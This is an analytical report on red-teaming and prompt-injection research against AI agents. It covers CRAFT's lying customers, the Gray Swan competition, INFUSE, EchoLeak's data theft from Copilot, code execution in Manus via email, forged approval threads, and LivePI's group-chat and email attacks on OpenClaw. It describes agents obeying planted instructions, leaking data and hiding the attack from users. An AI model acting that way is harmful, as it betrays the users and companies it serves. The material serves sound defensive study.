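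To get the right-hand column, Nakash and colleagues used a standard measure called pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ runs on a case succeed, the chance that a random choice of $k$ runs includes at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

A case that the attack breaks in one of four runs scores 25% for $k=1$, 50% for $k=2$ and 100% for $k=4$. CRAFT broke 17 of the 20 airline cases (85%) at least once in four runs. If every case had been equally vulnerable, with a 70% chance of failure per run, four independent runs would have broken about 99% of them. Repetition helped the attacker less than that, evidently because some cases were much harder than others.

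The advantage also varied between agents. With GPT-4o still as the attacker, CRAFT succeeded in 80.0% of runs against Qwen2.5-70B. Against DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded in 53.8%, barely more than the 52.5% for plain requests. Over all 25 pairings of five attacker models with five agent models, CRAFT averaged 61.1% and plain requests 46.7%.

Agents did better in the shop, where CRAFT succeeded in 2.5% of runs against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5-70B. This may be partly because an authentication rule requires one definite step before the agent acts, whereas the airline's rules depend on facts about the booking that a customer can misstate.

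Deception planning contributed most to CRAFT's success against GPT-4o on the airline cases. Removing it lowered the success rate from 70.0% to about 47%. Removing policy analysis lowered the rate to 55.0%, and removing the list of things to avoid mentioning resulted in only two fewer successes in 80 runs.

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences, all of which changed only the prompt. Telling the agent that the policy outranked the user had limited effect. Repeating the whole policy before every reply helped, and repeating only the relevant passages helped more. But against the best defence, CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of the cases within four runs, averaged over the agents.

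A likely reason is that the defences remind the agent of the rules, while CRAFT's customers lie about the facts. An agent can remember that insured passengers may cancel, yet still cancel an uninsured passenger's ticket because the passenger claims to have insurance. None of the defences made the agent check that claim against the booking.

The study gave the attacker the full policy, which is more realistic for an airline than for a company with confidential rules. It also used simulated customers. CRAFT did not learn from one run to the next, so a fraudster who learns from repeated attempts might do better. Newer models have long since replaced all five agent models.

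### Results for newer models

Developers publish safety tests in documents called system cards. Their coverage of malicious users is mostly about harmful acts and attempts to override instructions, and less about customers who lie to get a refund.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, would comply with malicious requests in agentic coding, in its coding product Claude Code, and on a computer with a graphical interface. In the agentic coding test, the model refused all 150 requests for code that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits, according to *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. It did worse in Claude Code, where the requests included malware and code for attacks that knock websites offline.

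A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still carry them out when acting as an agent. In pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on graphical interfaces, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its standard training was probably less effective on these interfaces.

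Later Claude models have not improved on every measure. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, and multi-turn conversations about as well as Mythos 5. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product improved both results, but a company that builds an assistant on the bare model would have to write its own instructions.

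Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing, and that Anthropic says they are just as robust. The drop could mean fewer false alarms, but the number of blocks alone cannot show how many attackers got through. In June, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested the earlier Fable 5 with multi-step hacking tasks. The safeguard handed every turn to the weaker Opus 4.8, O'Reilly told Information Age in *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*. Rephrasing the requests did not get past the safeguard, though the work it blocked was authorised.

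OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections, in which automated attackers posed as users and tried to override the system's or developer's instructions. OpenAI considers that test saturated. In separate tests of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A model can thus follow the operator's instructions almost perfectly and still give harmful help in response to roughly one jailbreak in twelve, at least before any outside safeguards intervene.

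OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI tightened their refusals and accepted that they would be less useful for permitted security work. A successful jailbreak could also do more harm than before, because GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor.

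Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026 and found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 models had the tracker's best results for prompt injection, but that test used instructions hidden in content, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle a hostile user.

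### Misuse or injection?

One could object that all this is ordinary misuse, because the user asks for something bad and the agent does it without anybody injecting anything. That is true of the fraudulent letter to the printing firm's customers, where the employee has at most jailbroken the model.

The payment to a new supplier is different because it overrides the company's rule. That makes it prompt injection by Willison's definition, and OpenAI tests such attacks under the name "direct injection".

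CRAFT's deceptions fit neither description well. When a passenger lies about having insurance, the agent still follows the airline's policy but applies it to a false fact. A human clerk might make the same mistake, and the airline would call the passenger's lie fraud.

The objection is therefore partly right about the name, but the operator still needs to know how the agent handles such a person. A model that resists 99.99% of attempts to override its instructions might still act on a customer's lies, so a tester should report the two kinds of failure separately.

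## An honest user whose tools return planted text

In the honest-user setting, the person instructing the agent wants nothing improper, and the attacker can only write text that a tool later returns. For example, an employee asks the office assistant whether anything urgent arrived overnight. One of the unread emails is an advertisement that contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the employee misses the deadline. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a scenario much like this in a public competition on Gray Swan's platform.

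Marking an email as read is harmless, and the employee might ask for it another day. As with the malicious links, it is wrong here only because the employee didn't ask for it and wouldn't want it.

The user is now the victim, or works for the victim. The assistant can check a dishonest employee's claims against genuine tool results, but with an honest employee it has to rely on the request and judge what it reads by whether acting on it would serve that request. An attacker who controls both channels could write a request that makes the planted text look relevant. The stranger behind the advertisement can't write the request, and the employee may notice that something is wrong.

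Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, turn this into a formal requirement. Keep the system instructions and the user's request fixed, and let $O$ be outside text chosen by an attacker. Let $O_0$ be a benign text with the same permitted content, meaning the content that the agent is allowed to use for its task. Then the agent should satisfy

$$\big|\Pr[\text{violation} \mid O] - \Pr[\text{violation} \mid O_0]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

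for some small $\varepsilon$. In other words, the planted text should hardly change the chance of a violation. The comparison with $O_0$ excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway. It also excludes some frauds. If an email from the printing firm gives a false account number, the permitted content itself has changed, so an assistant that pays the wrong account can still meet the requirement.

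### The steps of an attack

Four things have to happen before planted text does any harm:

1. A tool returns the text to the agent.
2. The model treats the text as an instruction, or as a fact it can trust.
3. The agent has a tool that can carry out the act.
4. Nothing stops the call.

The probability of harm is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Published success rates often cover only some of these steps.

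An assistant looking for one invoice may never open the advertisement, so the attack can fail at the first step. Testers usually assume this step succeeds. In the Gray Swan competition, the conversation already contained the planted text when the model took over.

For the second step, an attacker may not need to know what the user will ask. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* using TAP, a method in which one language model writes attacks, another scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the most promising attempts. Attacks tuned to work across many user requests did at least as well as attacks tuned to one. Success depended much more on the target model. Attacks tuned to a single request succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while TAP's success rate on GPT-5 was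 about 5%.

The third step depends on which tools the owner has connected. An assistant without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, but a coding agent that can run any command in a terminal has few such limits. An attack may therefore fail only because the agent was unable to do what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used, checks whether the agent can complete the attacker's task by also giving it that task as an ordinary user request.

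At the fourth step, the harness might reject the call or ask the user to approve it. Alpay and Alpay count a violation when the model proposes a forbidden action, so their results do not cover this step. Approval helps only if the user can see what is wrong. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked told users that the attacker's command came from a trusted maintainer when asking for permission.

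The user may still discover the attack afterwards and undo the damage, but people tend to read only the agent's final reply. Dziemian and colleagues argue that tool-call logs are too long and complex for most users to check, so their competition generally required attacks to stay hidden as well as succeed.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In 18 of them, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and finance. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The harmful act was always related to the agent's task. For example, an agent fixing a bug might be told to insert a backdoor.

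Participants wrote one passage in one source, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which tool call they had to cause. They could read the agent's response and try again with a new passage. Few real attackers know or see this much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. An attack over several turns could succeed more often.

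In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful call, and a language model scored the final reply on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the program, so an attack could count as successful even if the reply revealed it.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Judges scored only the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The 3.2% figure treats every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, which is probably close to the truth because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

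Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, for a fairer comparison with models that had none. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.1% on agents using a graphical interface and 2.5% on coding agents. Opus 4.5, however, had a higher rate on graphical interfaces (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%).

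The concealment requirement lowered these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the harmful call about 16% of the time, but only about half of those calls also passed the check on the reply. About a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful calls did. A thief who has received an irreversible payment may not care whether the user finds out, so the rate without the concealment requirement is more relevant for such attacks.

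Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded against Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues also found that attacks tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. Practising on a weak model therefore helps an attacker little against a strong one, but an attack that works on the strongest model is likely to work on many others.

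Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### One attempt and many

With the earlier formula for independent tries that all have the same success rate $p$, $1-(1-p)^k$, the competition's rates give these chances of at least one success in $k$ attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
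|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 3.2% (all models) | 28% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The competition's results show that the independence assumption is wrong. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across the 37 scenarios in the final results, or roughly 320 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, each scenario would have had about an 80% chance of being broken, and participants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. The main reason for the gap is probably that some scenarios were much harder than others, though some also received fewer attempts.

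When difficulty varies like this, putting the average rate into the formula overstates how many scenarios an attacker will break. Suppose half the scenarios are impossible to break and attacks on the other half succeed 6% of the time, for an average of 3%. After 50 attempts on each, the attacker should break about 95% of the easier half, or 48% of all scenarios. The formula with $p = 3\%$ predicts 78%. It overstates the share for any mixture of difficulties because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$.

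Claude Opus 4.6 is a more extreme example. VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's February 2026 tests on a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Someone who finds a good approach can reuse it, and several models in the competition began to fail faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps for this reason. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulated environment with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Resending a failed attack can also work, because a model's output is partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model,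 many failed, so some attacks that failed the first time would presumably have worked on a second try.

Dziemian (2026) points out in Gray Swan's summary of the competition, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, which makes even a 0.5% attack success rate a serious risk. But that rate applies only to the inputs that are attacks. An assistant that reads one well-made attack a day would have a 0.5% chance of failing each day and, if the attempts were independent, about an 84% chance of failing at least once in a year.

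### INFUSE and what counts as a success

Participants in the competition attacked a single turn of the agent's work. The benchmark *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tests longer jobs in a computer terminal, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. It has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, which aim to steal data, alter it without permission, gain extra privileges, disable safeguards or install malicious software. The attacks plant text in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output.

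The agent issued one terminal command per turn inside an isolated container. Nguyen and colleagues ran each attack only on tasks that had a suitable place for it, for a total of 26,220 attack runs on 19 models without added defences.

They scored every run in two ways. A rule-based verifier checked for concrete evidence, such as changed credentials or a stolen file. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of the run and judged whether the planted text had influenced what the agent did or decided. Averaged over the tested models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the verifier.

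The judge and the verifier disagreed on about 11% of all the runs that Nguyen and colleagues compared, including those with defences. The judge alone reported a successful attack in 3,367 runs, and the verifier alone in 1,022, so the judge was not simply more lenient. They examined 50 of the disagreements by hand. When only the judge reported success, the agent had usually started to follow the planted text without producing the result the verifier checked for. When only the verifier reported success, the agent had usually done something it would have done anyway, such as writing a file, that happened to match the verifier's rule.

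An agent that starts the attacker's task but doesn't finish it does the attacker little good. It has still treated a stranger's text as an instruction, so a tester who wants to find the agent's safety boundary should count the run as a failure. The verifier's score is better evidence of completed harm, as long as its rules don't also match ordinary work.

The choice of scorer also affects comparisons between models. The judge scored GPT-5 at 26.3% and GPT-5.4 at 12.6%, while the verifier scored them at 25.8% and 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score from the judge, 3.2%, but scored 11.4% with the verifier. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the 3.2% as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

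They also had people label 219 runs without seeing the judge's answers. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied. A majority vote of three models from different companies agreed with people much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini alone (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They deliberately included many runs on which the three models had disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini's error rate across the whole benchmark may be lower.

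Other tests define a successful attack differently. Alpay and Alpay look for an exact string in the agent's output, which misses a secret that the agent has paraphrased. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human participant's attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task, while automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's goal. The stricter rule favours attacks that an honest user is less likely to notice. Such attacks can be common, since GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of its INFUSE runs under attack.

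The harness also affects whether an attack succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in Claude Code or Codex, only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the others would probably also have failed on a second run in the original harness, so the change of harness may not explain the whole drop.

### Results from developers' system cards

System cards cover newer models, but developers choose different tests and report different numbers of attempts. Three of the sources below are secondary: VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, and Digital Applied (2026), which summarised Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

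| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use, no safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
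| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | up to 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The 0.41% for Fable 5 is probably an average over attempts. If so, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be higher. Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% on the same measure.

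The Gray Swan benchmark reuses successful attacks from the competitions. OpenAI used 1,810 of these attacks from early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use, and reported one figure for all three. The figure is the average, across scenarios, of the estimated chance of at least one success, so it allows for differences in difficulty. But the attacks are fixed, and an attacker who adapted them to the new model might do better.

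Both developers improved on their earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 27.0% on this benchmark and Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5%. The difference between Astra and Opus 5 is harder to interpret because the two companies may not have used the same attacks or safeguards. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the earlier model.

Anthropic reports that, in its tests of agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, though the true failure rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer flagship models since these tests.

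Even the results for a single model can conflict. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same system card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both could be right, since a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another.

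In a less conventional test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where planted posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

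## How planted text arrives by email and group chat

In the Gray Swan competition, the organisers put participants' text in front of the agent. A real attacker has to get it there, and email is the most open route because anyone who knows the address can write to it. Fewer people can post in a group chat, but some harnesses give a member's post the same authority as the owner's request.

In a 2026 report, Menlo found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 31% to their messaging apps, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

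### What the agent receives

An email or a chat post can reach the agent as several fields, and an attacker controls most of them.

| Tool | Field | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Subject and body | The sender |
| Email | Quoted earlier messages | The sender, who can edit or invent them |
| Email | Attachment | The sender, or whoever wrote the document the sender is passing on |
| Email | Sender's display name | The sender |
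| Email | Sender's address | The sending system, though the receiving mail server can check it |
| Chat | Message text | Any member |
| Chat | Sender's display name | The member, unless the company manages profiles |
| Chat | Channel name | Whoever creates or renames the channel |
| Chat | Shared contact or location pin | The member who shares it |

The agent may also receive text that the user never sees. Emails can contain HTML, the formatting language of web pages, which lets a sender make text invisible on screen. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an August 2026 laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint in which invisible text reached a summariser and changed its output. The summariser had no defences, so the test doesn't show how often a commercial assistant would fail.

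Some assistants receive emails without calling a tool. In Insinuator's *stealing emails via prompt injections* (2025), researchers got an email assistant to reveal what its model had in context, including the user's account, stored memories about the user and, if an email thread was open, information about that thread. A filter that scans only tool results could miss a planted email that arrives this way, just as it would miss a pasted one.

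Email agents can typically search, read and draft messages, and some can also send, forward and delete them. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private information, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Willison (2025), in a post on the EchoLeak attack, calls this combination the lethal trifecta. An inbox provides the first two and permission to send email provides the third, although EchoLeak worked without that permission.

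### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Security's account of the discovery. Only employees could use their company's Copilot, but it answered their questions by searching their files, internal sites, Teams chats and mailbox, which included emails from outside the company.

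The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an email with instructions that seemed to be for the human recipient. It never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about some work topic, and Copilot's search returned the email. Aim had made the email long and covered many topics, so that it would match many possible questions.
3. Copilot followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed one way of writing them.
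4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and in doing so sent the data to the attacker. A security policy on the page blocked unfamiliar sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allowed.

In the email, the attacker also asked the recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in *EchoLeak* that a victim would do this at least occasionally in normal work.

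Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. Displaying an answer is enough to leak data, though an owner who withholds the sending tool may think the data has no way out. Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files it had fetched for the question.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included stripping the troublesome links and images from incoming content and, reportedly, adding options to keep outside messages out of some Copilot tasks. The second change limits Copilot more, because it cannot answer questions about a supplier's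 invoice if it ignores outside email.

Ravia proposes the more general principle that an email from outside should not be able to make the model use internal data. EchoLeak breaks this principle, but so does some legitimate work. For example, an assistant that receives the printing firm's invoice should compare it with the company's order. A workable rule would probably have to restrict where internal data can go after the model uses it.

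The attack's novelty is debatable. Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia calls it a first because earlier attacks needed the user to direct the assistant to a malicious source or could steal only limited data. The security company PromptArmor found much the same weakness in the email app Superhuman. An unopened email caused the assistant to leak parts of more than 40 other emails in one response, through a Google service that the app's security policy allowed. Superhuman has fixed the weakness.

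### An email that ran code in Manus

EchoLeak depended on Copilot following instructions in the email. Manus, a general-purpose agent, triggered a different attack by trying to work out what an email contained.

Salt Labs, a security research group, connected Manus to Gmail and sent it an email with a hidden instruction. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the user. But according to the researchers, quoted in TechRadar, Manus had started to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it.

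The researchers then looked for text that the mechanism would not recognise in time. After trying other encodings, they wrote a short piece of JavaScript in an obscure form that hardly resembles code. Manus ran it on the server, apparently to decode the text for display, before warning the user.

The experiment showed that a stranger's email could run code in Manus's environment. Because the code was a harmless test statement, the experiment did not show what an attacker could have reached from there. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

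A tester who read only Manus's final reply, with its correct warning, might have recorded a pass.

### Forged approval threads

An email that simply tells the office assistant to pay a new supplier works only if the assistant takes orders from a stranger. Developers can train models not to do this, and filters can look for wording typical of such commands.

A forged approval can work without containing any command. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay every invoice that the finance director has approved. An attacker sends an invoice and quotes a fake earlier exchange below it, in which the director approves the payment. The assistant pays the invoice, following both the employee's request and the company's rule. Its only mistake is treating the forged approval as real.

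A forger can easily invent the quoted exchange because it is part of the email's body. In a genuine thread, the director's message also exists as a separate email with its own sender field. The attack resembles the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues describe, but the forger doesn't have to imitate the marks that a tool puts between records. The usual layout of a quoted reply may be convincing enough.

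Forcepoint tested a simple version of this attack in September 2026. Its researchers made six emails with the forged material in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or hidden (Ahmed, 2026, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*). They found that a forged thread could change an AI summary with no hidden text and nothing phrased as an instruction. Six emails are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that removing invisible text and scanning for commands would not block this attack.

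The forgery may do harm even if the agent has no payment tool. An employee who reads in the morning summary that the director approved an invoice may pay it. The agent's tool calls would look normal even though the summary is false.

The assistant can defend against this by looking for the director's original message in the mailbox or, better, by checking the company's approval system. Both checks use a record that the invoice's sender cannot write.

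### Why a shared chat blurs user and tool result

The harness determines whether a group chat post reaches the agent as a tool result or as a user message. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, takes its owner's instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, where other people may also be posting.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) examined how OpenClaw handles group chats. Under the default setting, any member could address the agent by mentioning its name. The harness added the member's post to the context with the role "user", the same role it gave the owner's messages, whereas the body of an email got a role that marked it as a tool result. OpenClaw separately restricted which tools non-owners could use, but *LivePI* found that these restrictions were not enough to stop a stranger's post from influencing the model.

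An attacker in the group chat therefore writes a complete user message. The attacker doesn't have to disguise the request as part of a document or wait for the owner to ask for something first. If the attacker asks for a summary of the inbox, the request looks to the model like an ordinary one from someone entitled to make it.

Shared contacts and location pins can also carry planted text. Bansal, in *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration*, describes research on these by the security company Imperva. OpenClaw passed their contents to the model without marking them as untrusted, which an attacker could use to run code. OpenClaw's developers patched the flaw in version 2026.4.23. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban had tested the earlier version 2026.3.24, but the patch concerned contacts and pins, so it is weak evidence that OpenClaw now handles ordinary group posts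 differently.

### LivePI: the same agent attacked by seven routes

Most tests of planted text use simulated services. For LivePI, published in May 2026, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban ran OpenClaw on a rented server with real accounts they controlled. The agent could run commands, browse the web, read and send Gmail, take part in group chats and spend a small balance of the cryptocurrency Solana. A successful attack could therefore send real emails or move real money.

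The attacker had five possible goals: to steal files related to a cryptocurrency wallet, turn off the firewall and automatic updates, run an untrusted script, forward a summary of private emails, or transfer cryptocurrency. The attacks came through seven "surfaces", the places where the agent met the attacker's material:

- WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups. A member asked the agent directly to carry out each goal, which gave 15 cases.
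- Email, a to-do list on the agent's machine, and a tutorial on a public web page. Each carried ten styles of planted text for each of five goals, or 150 cases in all.
- A code repository with a malicious package. The harmful code ran when the agent imported the package, and the team tried it for four goals.

They chose the ten styles from 77 templates after pilot runs. Several forged an approval. One listed reviewers who had supposedly signed off on the action, and another claimed that the user had approved it before the agent lost part of its memory. Unlike Forcepoint's forged thread, these texts also included instructions for what the agent should do next. The paper gives no success rates by style, so it doesn't show whether a forged approval works better than an extra checklist item.

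The honest user's requests made the attack somewhat easier. The user asked the agent to check five recent emails and reply, to complete the items on a to-do list in order, or to follow a tutorial's set-up steps. An agent asked only to summarise the same material would have had less reason to act on it.

GPT-5.3 judged each run from its record, and the team checked sent emails, transactions and system settings where the attacker's goal left such evidence. The paper defines a successful attack as one in which the planted material affected the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. However, GPT-5.3 was instructed to count concrete steps toward the goal as success too, and to record completion separately, so some of the successes may have been incomplete.

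The paper reports percentages, which convert to these numbers of successful attacks:

| Model | Group chats (15 cases) | Email (50) | To-do list (50) | Web tutorial (50) | Code repository (4) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 (10.7%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 28 (16.6%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 46 (27.2%) |
| GLM-5 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 47 (27.8%) |
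| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 50 (29.6%) |

Every group-chat attack succeeded on every model. Chen and colleagues, who used simulated services, also found communication tools the most exposed.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban consider the "user" role one of the main causes. That is plausible, but they did not test it by sending the same posts as tool results. The chat attacks also differed from the email attacks in being plain requests addressed to the agent, with no competing task. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role tags, at least in one small model, so relabelling the posts might not be enough. A more reliable fix would be for the harness to ignore requests from anyone but the owner.

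The 15 chat cases are also weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would be, because they used one kind of message for five goals and all three apps passed posts to the model in the same way.

### What the total hides

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18 of 169 cases (10.7%). Fifteen of the 18 came through group chat, where all five models failed every time. Of the rest, one came by email and two through the repository. Replacing Opus 4.6 with another of these models would not have helped against the group chat attacks, but changing the harness might have.

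The total also mixes different threat models. In the group chats, the attacker wrote the user message, as in the single-channel setting. Only the 150 cases with emails, to-do lists and tutorials test what an honest user's agent does with planted text. In the repository attacks, the malicious code runs on import whether or not the model has seen it, so the agent's mistake is to trust the package.

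On the 150 planted-text cases alone, the success rates were:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.7%
- Kimi K2.5: 6.0%
- GPT-5.3-Codex: 18.0%
- GLM-5: 18.7%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 20.7%

Gemini's overall rate was less than three times that of Opus 4.6, but planted text succeeded 31 times against Gemini and only once against Opus 4.6. That difference is far too large to be luck, though the exact ratio is unreliable because each case seems to have been run only once. With one success in 50 emails, Opus 4.6's true rate for attacks like these could plausibly be as high as 10%.

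Models with similar totals can also have opposite weaknesses. GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5 differed by only one success overall, but Codex failed on ten emails and GLM-5 on three, while on the to-do list GLM-5 failed 25 times and Codex 17. The totals in the last column of the table would be almost no help to a company choosing between them for an assistant that mostly reads email.

Each surface's weight in the total depends on how many styles of attack suited it. Email has 50 cases because the team had ten wordings for it, while each chat app has five because it needed only one wording. If all seven surfaces counted equally, Opus 4.6's rate would rise from 10.7% to about 50%. Neither figure estimates the risk to a particular company, which depends on the routes its agent has open and how often attackers use them.

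All five models now have successors, but a newer model would still receive a stranger's post in the same role if the harness stayed the same.

### LivePI's defence

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban also tested a defence on GPT-5.3-Codex. A first layer searches text for patterns typical of injections before the model reads it. A second layer examines each tool call before it runs, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. The team added seven rules for sensitive parts of their set-up, such as wallet files, firewall settings and email.

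With both layers on, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. The team then gave the agent 123 ordinary tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark for OpenClaw agents. The agent made 899 tool calls, of which the defence held eight for approval and blocked one.

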